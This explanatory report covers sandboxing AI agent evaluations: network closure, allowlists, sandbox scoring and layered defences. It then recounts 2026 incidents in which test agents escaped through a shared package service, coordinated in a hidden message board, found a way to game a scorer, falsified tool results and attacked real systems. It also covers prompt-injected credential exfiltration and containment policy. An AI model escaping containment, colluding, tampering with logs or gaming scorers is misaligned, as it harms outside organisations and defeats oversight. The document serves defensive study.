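The study gives no overall ranking, and no product did well on every question. Only gVisor fully met the study's standard for resisting escape. That is useful evidence for gVisor but weaker evidence about whole classes of sandbox, because the study included only one container product and one user-space kernel. Four of the container product's five blocked protections came from a single setting chosen by its developers, and developers of other container products may choose differently. Nobody attempted an escape in the study, so its conclusions about resistance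 are based on the products' designs and past vulnerabilities.

### Closing the network

Evaluators need to control network access separately from host isolation, because an agent that is strongly isolated from the host can still send requests to someone else's server. The safest starting point is to block all outbound traffic and then allow only what the task needs.

A test environment should deny network connections by default because nobody can rely on the model to refuse harmful instructions. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so there was little to trigger the model's safeguards. A closed network would have blocked the transfer even when Claude complied.

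*RecreationWorld* (2026), a set of environments in which agents rebuild existing software, uses firewall rules to stop agents from cheating by downloading the original program. The rules let the agent's user account connect only to its own machine and to the model, and the run does not start if they fail to load. The Android version has no confirmed filter of this kind, and the paper says the other measures there reduce exposure but do not guarantee isolation.

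Someone other than the task's author should decide on exceptions to isolation. Evaluators often use tasks written by many people, and one author may request internet access just to make installation easier. Under the guide to hardening high-risk evaluations from METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, authors cannot grant their own tasks access. If a task requests internet access in a batch that forbids it, the software rejects the task at the start. Permission to use the internet also does not give a task access to other machines in METR's own cluster.

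#### Allowed destinations

A list of allowed destinations is narrower than open internet access, but each entry may permit more than the evaluator intended. Claude Cowork, for example, had to contact Anthropic's servers. A malicious file in a user's folder led Claude to upload other files through that connection to an attacker's account. The filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the list. Anthropic concluded that allowing a destination means allowing every function available there, and changed the filter to accept only requests that carry the current session's token.

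An evaluator should ask what the agent could do at each destination. A website that lets people read documentation may also let them post messages or store files. If the task only requires reading, the filter should block everything else. Saving the necessary pages in the sandbox may be simpler.

#### Local copies of software packages

Programming agents often need to install packages, so CAISI left internet access open in its programming tests. With a local copy of the packages, agents can install them without internet access. The evaluator can download the required versions before the test, check them, and leave out anything released after the task's date. *RecreationWorld* similarly uses packages loaded in advance for its Android builds.

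The local copy of the package repository should contain only packages the evaluator has already approved. Some package servers fetch missing files from the internet on request, which saves preparation time but indirectly connects the sandbox to the internet. With a fixed copy, an agent may fail because a package is missing, so evaluators need to test their own solution to each task with the network closed.

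#### Credentials for one run

An agent sometimes needs a credential, such as a password or access token, to use a model or a database. The evaluator can issue a new credential for each run with only the necessary permissions and cancel it at the end, so any copy the agent makes soon stops working. Anthropic gives each Cowork session a token of this kind and can cancel it without affecting the user's account.

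Keeping the credential out of the sandbox is better still. In *RecreationWorld*, a proxy (a program that passes on requests) holds the real credential for the model. The agent can't steal the credential but can still use the model through the proxy, so a spending limit and a list of permitted requests are also necessary.

### Why a shared service becomes part of the boundary

After closing the sandbox's network, an evaluator may still let the agent reach a few internal services, such as the model proxy, the package server and the results store. These services have connections that the sandbox lacks. If one of them can reach the internet, a fault in it may let the agent reach the internet too. That service is therefore part of the sandbox's boundary, and the evaluator has to secure it to the same standard as the rest.

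AISI demonstrated a milder version of this problem with OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent. The institute blocked the agent's access to outside networks, leaving only internal proxies to language models, and asked it to find out what it could about its surroundings. The agent did not leave the sandbox, but it identified AISI by name, inferred the full name of the person running it, and worked out part of the institute's cloud infrastructure and a timeline of its research. Some of the clues were names in network settings and security certificates.

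Shared services can also connect tests to each other. If two agents can write to the same package server or database, one can leave information for the other, even though their sandboxes have no direct connection. Giving each run its own copy of the service prevents this. If that is too expensive, agents should not have permission to write to the shared copy.

Custom services deserve the most suspicion. Anthropic found that the virtual-machine software, gVisor and the kernel's filters had been dependable across its products, while the filter it wrote itself had failed. This makes sense, since attackers and researchers have spent years looking for faults in widely used isolation software and much less time on any one company's proxy. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* made a similar criticism after OpenAI's test reached Hugging Face in July 2026. It reported that a proxy was the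 sandbox's only permitted exit, and that a fault in the proxy gave the models a way out. The chief executive of Coder, a software vendor, wrote the article from public reports.

### AISI's three axes

AISI's toolkit classifies isolation along three axes, because a test may need to be strict on one and relaxed on another. The tooling axis covers which tools the model has and whether it can run code. The host axis covers how well the sandbox prevents the model from escaping to the host machine or damaging it. The network axis covers which outside systems the model can contact.

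A single scale from "low" to "high" security would poorly describe test environments that restrict different things. A test of how well a model researches current events might allow web searches but not code execution. A test of hacking ability might give the agent every available tool inside a virtual machine with no internet access.

The toolkit has plugins for three kinds of environment. Docker Compose runs containers and is the easiest to start with. Kubernetes manages larger groups of containers and suits more complex environments. Proxmox runs full virtual machines, which AISI intends for high-risk tests. AISI has helped three organizations use these plugins: CAISI, METR and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems.

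AISI advises using more secure sandboxes for stronger models and higher stakes, rather than one level for every test. It recommends that a senior person responsible for the risk decide each case with the technical lead. The accompanying protocol gives them a common vocabulary. Andronchik and Lokhmakov, for instance, use its code T0.H2.N2, which has a letter for each axis, to describe the situation their comparison assumes. In 2025 AISI was mainly worried about agents damaging infrastructure by accident, but it was also running more tests of deliberate escape and studying defences against models that might attack their sandboxes.

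### Scoring enforcement from 0 to 4

The three axes leave out some important things, such as credentials and logs. georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, published in 2026, divides a sandbox into seven layers: isolation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and records. It scores each layer from 0 to 4 by how hard its enforcement is to bypass. The network examples below come from *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a guide to using the scores.

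| Score | Kind of enforcement | Network example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Full network access |
| 1 | The program can ignore it | A setting that asks programs to use a proxy |
| 2 | Separate software enforces it, but the operator can change it | A proxy that all traffic has to pass through |
| 3 | The kernel enforces it, and nobody can loosen it during the run | A kernel filter on addresses |
| 4 | The resource does not exist in the sandbox | No network connection |

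Scoring each layer separately shows where protection is uneven. E2B, a microVM product, scores 4 in the taxonomy for isolation from the host but 1 for credentials, because the agent can read them. georgebuilds considers a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed credentials the most common setup, and warns that it gives a false sense of security.

The scores are less reliable as a measure of risk. The guide gives microVMs a 4 on the grounds that there is nothing to attack. That is true of a missing network connection, but a microVM has a monitor with simulated devices, which can be attacked. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted three actual or potential escapes in microVM engines within two years. The guide also gives gVisor the same score, 3, as a container with a good kernel filter, although gVisor exposes much less of the host. Its table of isolation methods omits separate or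 disconnected computers.

The taxonomy scores a combination of products by taking the highest score at each layer. The guide sensibly adds that a layer that depends on the sandbox's isolation cannot be stronger than that isolation. If an agent escapes from a virtual machine, a file rule inside the machine no longer matters, but a log on another computer may survive. The highest score still does not account for faults that the combined products introduce or share.

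The taxonomy's author announced its first version while it was still awaiting community review. TechRadar's contributor welcomed the scale but noted that most product scores came from documentation rather than tests, and that no layer covered the response after containment fails. The scores also don't reflect how quickly an alert reaches a person. The contributor tried to score OpenAI's test environment after the July incident, but public reports lacked the information needed to score several layers.

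### The arithmetic of layers

Combining barriers can reduce risk enormously if they fail independently. Suppose that a test has three layers and that each fails in 1 per cent of runs. If one failure makes the others no more likely, the chance that all three fail in the same run is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

That is once in a million runs. Now suppose that a single fault can disable all three layers at once, and that it occurs in 0.5 per cent of runs. The total chance of failure is the chance of that fault, plus the chance that all three layers fail without it:

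0.005 + (0.995 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.005001

The risk is about 0.5 per cent per run, which is 5,000 times the risk with independent layers. Over 1,000 runs, the evaluator should expect about five failures. A fourth independent layer would barely change that number, but halving the chance of the shared fault would halve it.

Layers of protection can easily share a weakness. A container and a process restriction inside it both depend on the host's kernel, so a serious kernel bug may defeat both. In the container product that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested, the setting that gave the container special privileges ruled out four protections. If an agent finds an administrator's password that controls the virtual machines, the firewall and the logs, it can compromise all three.

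Evaluators can make layers more independent by running them on separate computers. The sandbox might be a microVM on one computer, with the network filter on another and the logs on a third, each with its own administrator account. The layers should also use different software, since copies of the same program have the same bugs. This setup takes more work to maintain, and a mistake in the template used to configure all three machines would still affect every layer.

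The percentages here are only illustrations, and real failures are unlikely to be random. A wrong setting may be present in every run or in none. A capable agent can also keep trying, and what it learns at one layer may help it get past the next. An evaluator who multiplies small probabilities without checking whether the failures share a cause will therefore tend to underestimate the risk, especially when the agent is trying to get out.

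## What happened when test environments failed in 2026?

From July 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents had attacked real computer systems during tests. The main cases all happened in cybersecurity evaluations, in which an agent has to break into a target. In each case, the evaluators had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity to measure the models' full ability.

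The boundary around the agents failed in three ways. At OpenAI, agents broke through it. In tests built by Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for AI developers, the internet connection had been left open by mistake. At the UK's AISI, the evaluators had opened the connection deliberately.

| Date (2026) | Operator | Intended boundary | What the agents reached | Who noticed | After how long |
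|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI | No direct internet access; software packages from an internal service | Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face cut off access after two days; OpenAI found its own link after nine |
| From April | Anthropic, with Irregular | No internet access | Systems of three organisations | Anthropic, in a review of past runs | About three months for the earliest |
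| January | Anthropic, with Irregular | No internet access | Systems of outside organisations | Anthropic, in a second search | About seven months |
| 25–28 July | AISI | Internet open, AISI's internal systems closed | A public code-sharing site and its users | AISI's general security monitoring | About three days |

### OpenAI: agents broke through the boundary

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the intended design gave each run its own container and used separate controls to limit what the container could contact. Agents were given an internal package service for installing software instead of access to public registries.

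Many runs used the same package service with the same login. The service could fetch files from outside the test environment, so it was part of the environment's boundary.

The problems began during training, two months before the intrusion. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files that it could not open. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed. Four days later, an agent with a similar problem left a note in the service asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents soon found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the service. An internal team saw some of this activity at about the same time.

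On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package service. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents carried on until late on 4 July, when their traffic made the service unavailable.

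Another alert on 5 July led responders to the unauthorised administrator account. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness the agents had used and reported it to the software's developer. On 7 July OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations with a rebuilt service, which the agents still shared and which could still reach the internet. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

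Agents got out again on 8 July, through a different fault in the same service. The next day, an agent gained control of the virtual machine containing its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, and the agent then bypassed them through the package service.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of this. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, also took part.

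Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking on its own data. On 19 July an alert exposed the agents, but it concerned their activity inside OpenAI's own systems, not the intrusion at Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. By then, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security-monitoring tool. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

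### How 1,200 separate agents worked together

OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, although they often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

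The agents divided up the work. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of them on. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task because the results would help the rest. "Recruiters" looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets to run these experiments. METR judged that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved some of the results alone, though it could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. An evaluator who designs containment for one agent at a time may therefore underestimate what many agents can do once they find a place to communicate.

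OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce passing answers to any task. They held back from using it because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer. As METR understands it, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the test could have produced false scores even without the attack on Hugging Face.

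Agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions. METR found falsified tool results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7 per cent). The attempts it saw were small trials, but it could not rule out larger, harder-to-detect ones. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different runs or different logs. Until someone reconciles them, it would be unwise to rely on these transcripts without checking them against records from outside the sandbox.

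METR's investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed seven questions with the investigators and could remove non-public information. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. The investigators had six days on site, could not run the research model and relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's handling of the alerts, so the public account of the 27 June decision comes from OpenAI alone.

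### The tasks that no model had solved

No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks in OpenAI's evaluations. They made up 22 per cent of the test, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Some of these tasks were impossible because the target could not be broken into through the specified weakness. ExploitGym's developers had not intended this. Impossible tasks are not always easy to identify, because a task that no model has solved may just be very hard.

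Part of the pattern may arise because agents work longer on hard tasks. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. The figures do not separate the effect of impossible tasks from the effect of giving a persistent agent a long time to explore.

Every honest attempt at an impossible task scores zero, so the task cannot measure ability and evaluators lose nothing by removing it. But they need very hard tasks to distinguish the best models, and repeated failures don't show whether a task is impossible or just very hard. The safest approach is to include only tasks that someone has solved in the intended way.

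### Irregular: the boundary was never there

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic found three incidents across six runs, all involving an environment operated by Irregular. Claude had internet access in these runs because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, although it was told in the prompts that it had none.

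In each task, Claude had to find a piece of secret information on another machine. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it in the hour or so before the registry removed it. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. For much of these runs, the models treated real systems as part of the exercise.

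Anthropic started its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and had identified the three incidents by the next day. By 30 July it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. These incidents might have remained unknown if OpenAI's agents had not been caught.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but even an event this rare is likely to happen when developers run tests on this scale. The count was also too low, because the first search had missed some transcripts of runs with internet access. Anthropic's staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, and identified a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January.

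Anthropic's later assessment of all four incidents describes a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents, which occurred across seven runs, and nothing else as serious.

Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'* reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google also disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw, so errors at one supplier affected four developers. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the isolation controls had not been set up as intended. He blamed human error and time pressure, and said the models had not subverted any safeguards.

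Lahav called the repair very straightforward and said Irregular had completed it within a day. But a connection of this kind had been open in January, and neither Irregular nor Anthropic noticed until July. A simple check from inside the sandbox before each test could have revealed it. According to Bloomberg, Lahav has disclosed few technical details, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the same setting was wrong every time.

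### AISI: the boundary was open on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, in which AISI was comparing an old cyber range with a new one. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's internal systems, and no agent tried to break out of them. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools and work under conditions similar to a human attacker's.

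In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and deceived real people in the attempt. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that several attempts had nearly succeeded and that human vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, had stopped them.

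Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The other five models took none in a total of 44 runs. These percentages are only roughly comparable because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and instructions on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and later agents found and used them. Isolating the virtual machines from each other could not prevent this while they could all reach the same public website.

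The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July but triggered no alert for three days because AISI had no monitor on the evaluation itself. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Within an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines, a much better response than OpenAI's in June.

The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had run the agents without any network restrictions. Because the safety filters were also off, he found the attacks entirely unsurprising. The criticism is fair, and AISI concluded that containment should not depend on a model's restraint. AISI says it uses detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

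### Further cases up to November

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second outside tester announced similar cases on 4 August, the same day as AISI. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed two more escapes from tests. In one, a model broke into a real website.

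In November, *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) described an internal OpenAI model that tried to reach the internet by another route after its permitted connection failed. This fits the finding from OpenAI's earlier investigation that models were especially likely to probe their surroundings when an expected tool or connection was missing.

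### Why did it happen?

The organisations offer four main explanations: bad configuration, the models' behaviour, badly designed tasks and slow responses.

Misconfiguration best explains how agents got out of Irregular's tests. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Misconfiguration does not explain AISI's case, because AISI chose to leave its network open. OpenAI's case involved previously unknown software faults and a design that gave many agents the same login to a service with outside access.

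Even at Irregular, the open connection does not explain what the models did with it. Anthropic at first called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the effort to make a model act as its developers intend), but later changed its mind. In its fuller assessment, Anthropic faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing and for taking harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It also admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said about its own beliefs.

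The differences between models support this revised view. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. AISI's models also behaved very differently under the same network settings. If configuration were the whole explanation, the models should have behaved more alike. Anthropic is cautious about the simulated results because the models may act differently on the real internet.

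Task design played a part in all three kinds of failure. ExploitGym contained impossible tasks. Opus 4.7 and Anthropic's research model attacked real targets after having trouble reaching the intended ones, and the early version of Opus 4.6 turned to outside systems after it could not abort its task. Some of AISI's prompts misled agents into believing that no permitted solution existed. But AISI's agents also misbehaved in some runs that gave them everything they needed, so making every task solvable would reduce the risk but not remove it.

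Slow response matters most in OpenAI's case because OpenAI had the clearest warnings. Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the intrusion alone, since the July agents were in new runs and used a different fault, but it would have given OpenAI more time to find the message board and ask why the agents were using it.

The delay may also have made the research model behind most of the intrusion more dangerous, because it had trained while agents could use the message board and reach the internet through the package service. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for using unintended tools and channels. During one of the training runs that contributed to this model, its probing of infrastructure and its more serious unauthorised sharing with other agents increased. The effects of a fault in a test-bed can therefore continue after the fault is repaired if the same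 environment is also used for training, because the model may have learned to look for similar faults elsewhere.

### What did each organisation change?

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, removed the package service from the research environment and stopped all use of the research model. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with one layer of network controls at the sandbox and a separate one around the wider group of machines. It is also using its own models to look for weaknesses in its defences.

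OpenAI has expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff of a problem within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That may be right, but people received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue, so the rule about pausing is probably more important than the faster alerts.

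Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause in outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, stronger isolation for high-risk sandboxes and a new monitor. When a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

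Anthropic also asked outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these rules:

- run tests without internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation;
- ask the model to try to escape first, under close supervision and without internet access;
- confirm that each task is solvable in principle;
- state which targets and actions are in scope;
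- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout the run, and stop it if it goes out of scope.

The scope has to be an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than a claim that the model has no access. A false claim of that kind contributed to the problem in Irregular's tests.

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But Anthropic's experiments suggest that the effect of instructions may fade during a long run. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder of the scope inserted just before the next action, the model stopped 90 per cent of the time, but this fell to 40 per cent when three turns separated the reminder from the action. The original run had 1,881 actions,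 so a single instruction at the start would be a poor substitute for a closed network.

Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. But a different monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. A monitor that also checks network traffic has evidence that does not depend on the model's reasoning.

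AISI is adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges, along with monitors that can block an action during a run. It will check that tasks can be solved by the intended route, and it is searching past evaluations for similar behaviour. Its evaluators will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

Future tests may still use the internet. Lahav and AISI both argue that controlled access to realistic online environments may be the best way to measure some models' hacking ability. Anthropic says that when outside evaluators need internet access to test an unreleased model, it will work with them to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

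## How much containment does each level of capability call for?

An evaluator needs to know what an AI system can do to choose the right containment, but has to test the system to find out. Babcock and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe "are not necessarily safe themselves". An evaluator who underestimates the system's capabilities may discover the mistake only when the system escapes.

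The danger is greatest when developers don't expect a system to be capable. The 2016 paper warned that the first system with human-level general intelligence might come unexpectedly from a design meant for narrower tasks, and that its developers might then run it without suitable precautions. AISI made a milder version of this mistake in July 2026, when it gave much stronger models the open internet access it had judged acceptable for earlier ones.

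### Ways around the circularity

The simplest approach is to start with tight limits and loosen them gradually. This can waste time if the limits are tighter than necessary, but it lowers the risk that a model harms someone outside the test-bed before anyone notices. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes first training and testing a model in sandboxes with no live internet access, then letting employees use it for practical work, and finally releasing it. The model has to pass a safety review before each step.

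Tight limits also hide abilities, so a thousand uneventful runs without a shell are little evidence of how a system will behave on its first run with one. Loosening any limit is therefore a new experiment, and an evaluator who changes one limit at a time has a better chance of tracing a problem to its cause.

A developer can also test a model repeatedly during training, so that each version tested is only slightly more capable than the last. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists testing before deployment, during training and after deployment among the features that developers' policies share. Repeated testing works if capability grows gradually. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues noted that experts disagreed considerably over whether it would, or whether a self-improving system would leap ahead between two tests.

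The training environment needs a boundary as strong as the one around a test. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet through the package service in May 2026, during training and weeks before the ExploitGym run. A smaller training run can give some warning of what a larger one will produce. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, while it studied smaller ones.

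Testing dangerous skills one at a time lets an evaluator match the limits to the skill. The evaluator can block contact with people when testing hacking against a local target, and block shell access when testing persuasion. The 2017 guidelines similarly connect skills to escape routes. A system good at planning and hacking might escape through a software flaw, while one good at manipulation might get a person to release it.

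Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* explains how to turn test results for one skill into a level. Evaluators group the tasks by difficulty, run each task several times, and find the difficulty at which the success rate falls to a chosen threshold, such as 10 per cent. Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of tasks at difficulty 3, 20 per cent at difficulty 4 and 6 per cent at difficulty 5. Its success rate falls to 10 per cent between difficulties 4 and 5, so an evaluator might put the model at level 4.

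A 10 per cent threshold may be reasonable for describing ability, but it is too high for choosing containment, because a single success is enough for an escape. A model with a 6 per cent chance of success per attempt has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts (1 − 0.94⁵⁰). Combining skills can also increase the risk. Irregular gives the example of a model that can write targeted phishing messages but do nothing else. It is no threat as an autonomous attacker on a large company's network, but the risk rises sharply if it also has basic knowledge of how to exploit flaws and move between machines.

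Evaluators can test a model's ability to escape on a weaker copy of the test-bed's boundary. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on models that could cause severe harm, calls these tests canary evaluations. A model that cannot get past the weaker boundary probably cannot get past the real one, unless the real test-bed has a weakness that the copy lacks. For example, tests on a copy of OpenAI's sandbox without the shared package service would have missed the route that the agents took in July.

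Capability tests can underestimate a system, so the evaluator also needs a safety margin. OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound, because better tools and prompts may draw out more ability later. On 7 August 2026 it decided that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI confirmed the level on 1 September. If it had waited until then to act, work would have continued under the weaker rules for more than three weeks.

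### Light, medium and heavy containment

In 2016 Babcock and colleagues sorted containment measures by how much they cost the developer, and in 2017 they added more examples.

| Level | Cost to the developer | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Small, like adopting a software library | Virtual machines, firewalls, software sandboxes, an accessible off-switch |
| Medium | Noticeable, but within the same order of magnitude | Outside supervision in real time, specialised hardware, preventing the system from learning about its researchers between runs |
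| Heavy | Severe loss of speed, convenience or usefulness | A few yes/no answers as the only output, running the whole system in encrypted form, a data centre in a very inaccessible place |

Light containment suits groups that do not expect to build a dangerous system. It only has to hold until they notice they have made a breakthrough. Medium containment is for developers who know their system may be close to human ability. The supervision in the table would require regular drills in stopping a run, because people who have never practised may hesitate.

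Heavy containment is for a system so capable that the evaluator has to assume it will find any weakness. The evaluator therefore wants strong theoretical reasons to believe that nothing can get around the barrier. Encrypting the whole computation, for example, would leave the system's activity meaningless to the outside world until someone decrypted the result.

Containment measures are sorted into the three levels by how much of a burden they impose, not by how strong they are, and engineers can change that burden. A reliable measure that doesn't work with researchers' usual software counts as medium until someone makes it compatible, and then it may count as light. This is one reason Babcock and colleagues wanted the work to start early.

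### What competing developers will pay for

In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues predicted that a competitive race would rule out heavy containment, because any developer who used it would fall behind. Responsible developers would probably accept medium measures, while developers who thought they were far from a breakthrough would accept only simple and convenient ones. Babcock and colleagues also warned that researchers might disable part of an awkward container to get their work done, so an inconvenient design can be less safe than it looks.

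OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident fits this prediction fairly well. It estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models, which is well within the medium range. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. A second pause, after another model reached the internet on 20 September, lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Both pauses were expensive but temporary, and OpenAI paused training only after its agents had caused real incidents.

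The case for containment is harder to make when it means cutting off the internet permanently. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that disconnecting AI data centres would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify this burden for a company acting alone. In September an OpenAI security engineer said that disconnection is also difficult because training requires many different tools and resources, and thousands of researchers build and change the environments.

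In October, OpenAI nevertheless announced that it would train its most advanced models without access to the open internet. It built a large, indexed collection of stored web pages for the models to use instead, along with simulated online environments. This gives up less than the heavy measures of 2017 because the models can still practise research on the stored pages. Anthropic had begun restricting its newer models' internet access two weeks earlier, and a limit that competitors share puts each of them at much less of a disadvantage.

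The *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition limits how far the requirements can fall, but one careless company could still lead several others to lower theirs.

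### What triggers stricter containment?

Most developers' safety policies use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger new requirements. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High threshold would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical threshold would create a threat with no ready precedent.

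In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it can automate either complete attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. It counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

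A High model requires security controls during development, including isolated workloads and restricted access, and further safeguards before release. A Critical model requires safeguards against severe harm during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The 2025 framework did not specify these safeguards. OpenAI said it would halt development until it had specified them, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

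OpenAI's *Path to Astra* names Astra, which arrived before the framework update, as the first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI was still planning that update, while some Astra training and testing continued under newly written security requirements. OpenAI responded before it was certain of the level, but it had to design the controls while deciding which work could safely resume.

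A more basic weakness of the thresholds as a guide to containment is that they measure how much harm a model could do to society, while a test-bed can fail at a much lower level of ability. OpenAI had not classified any model as Critical when its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had recognised in its framework that a High model able to act for long periods might get around sandboxes and monitors, but the safeguards it required against a misbehaving model applied to large-scale use inside the company, not to tests.

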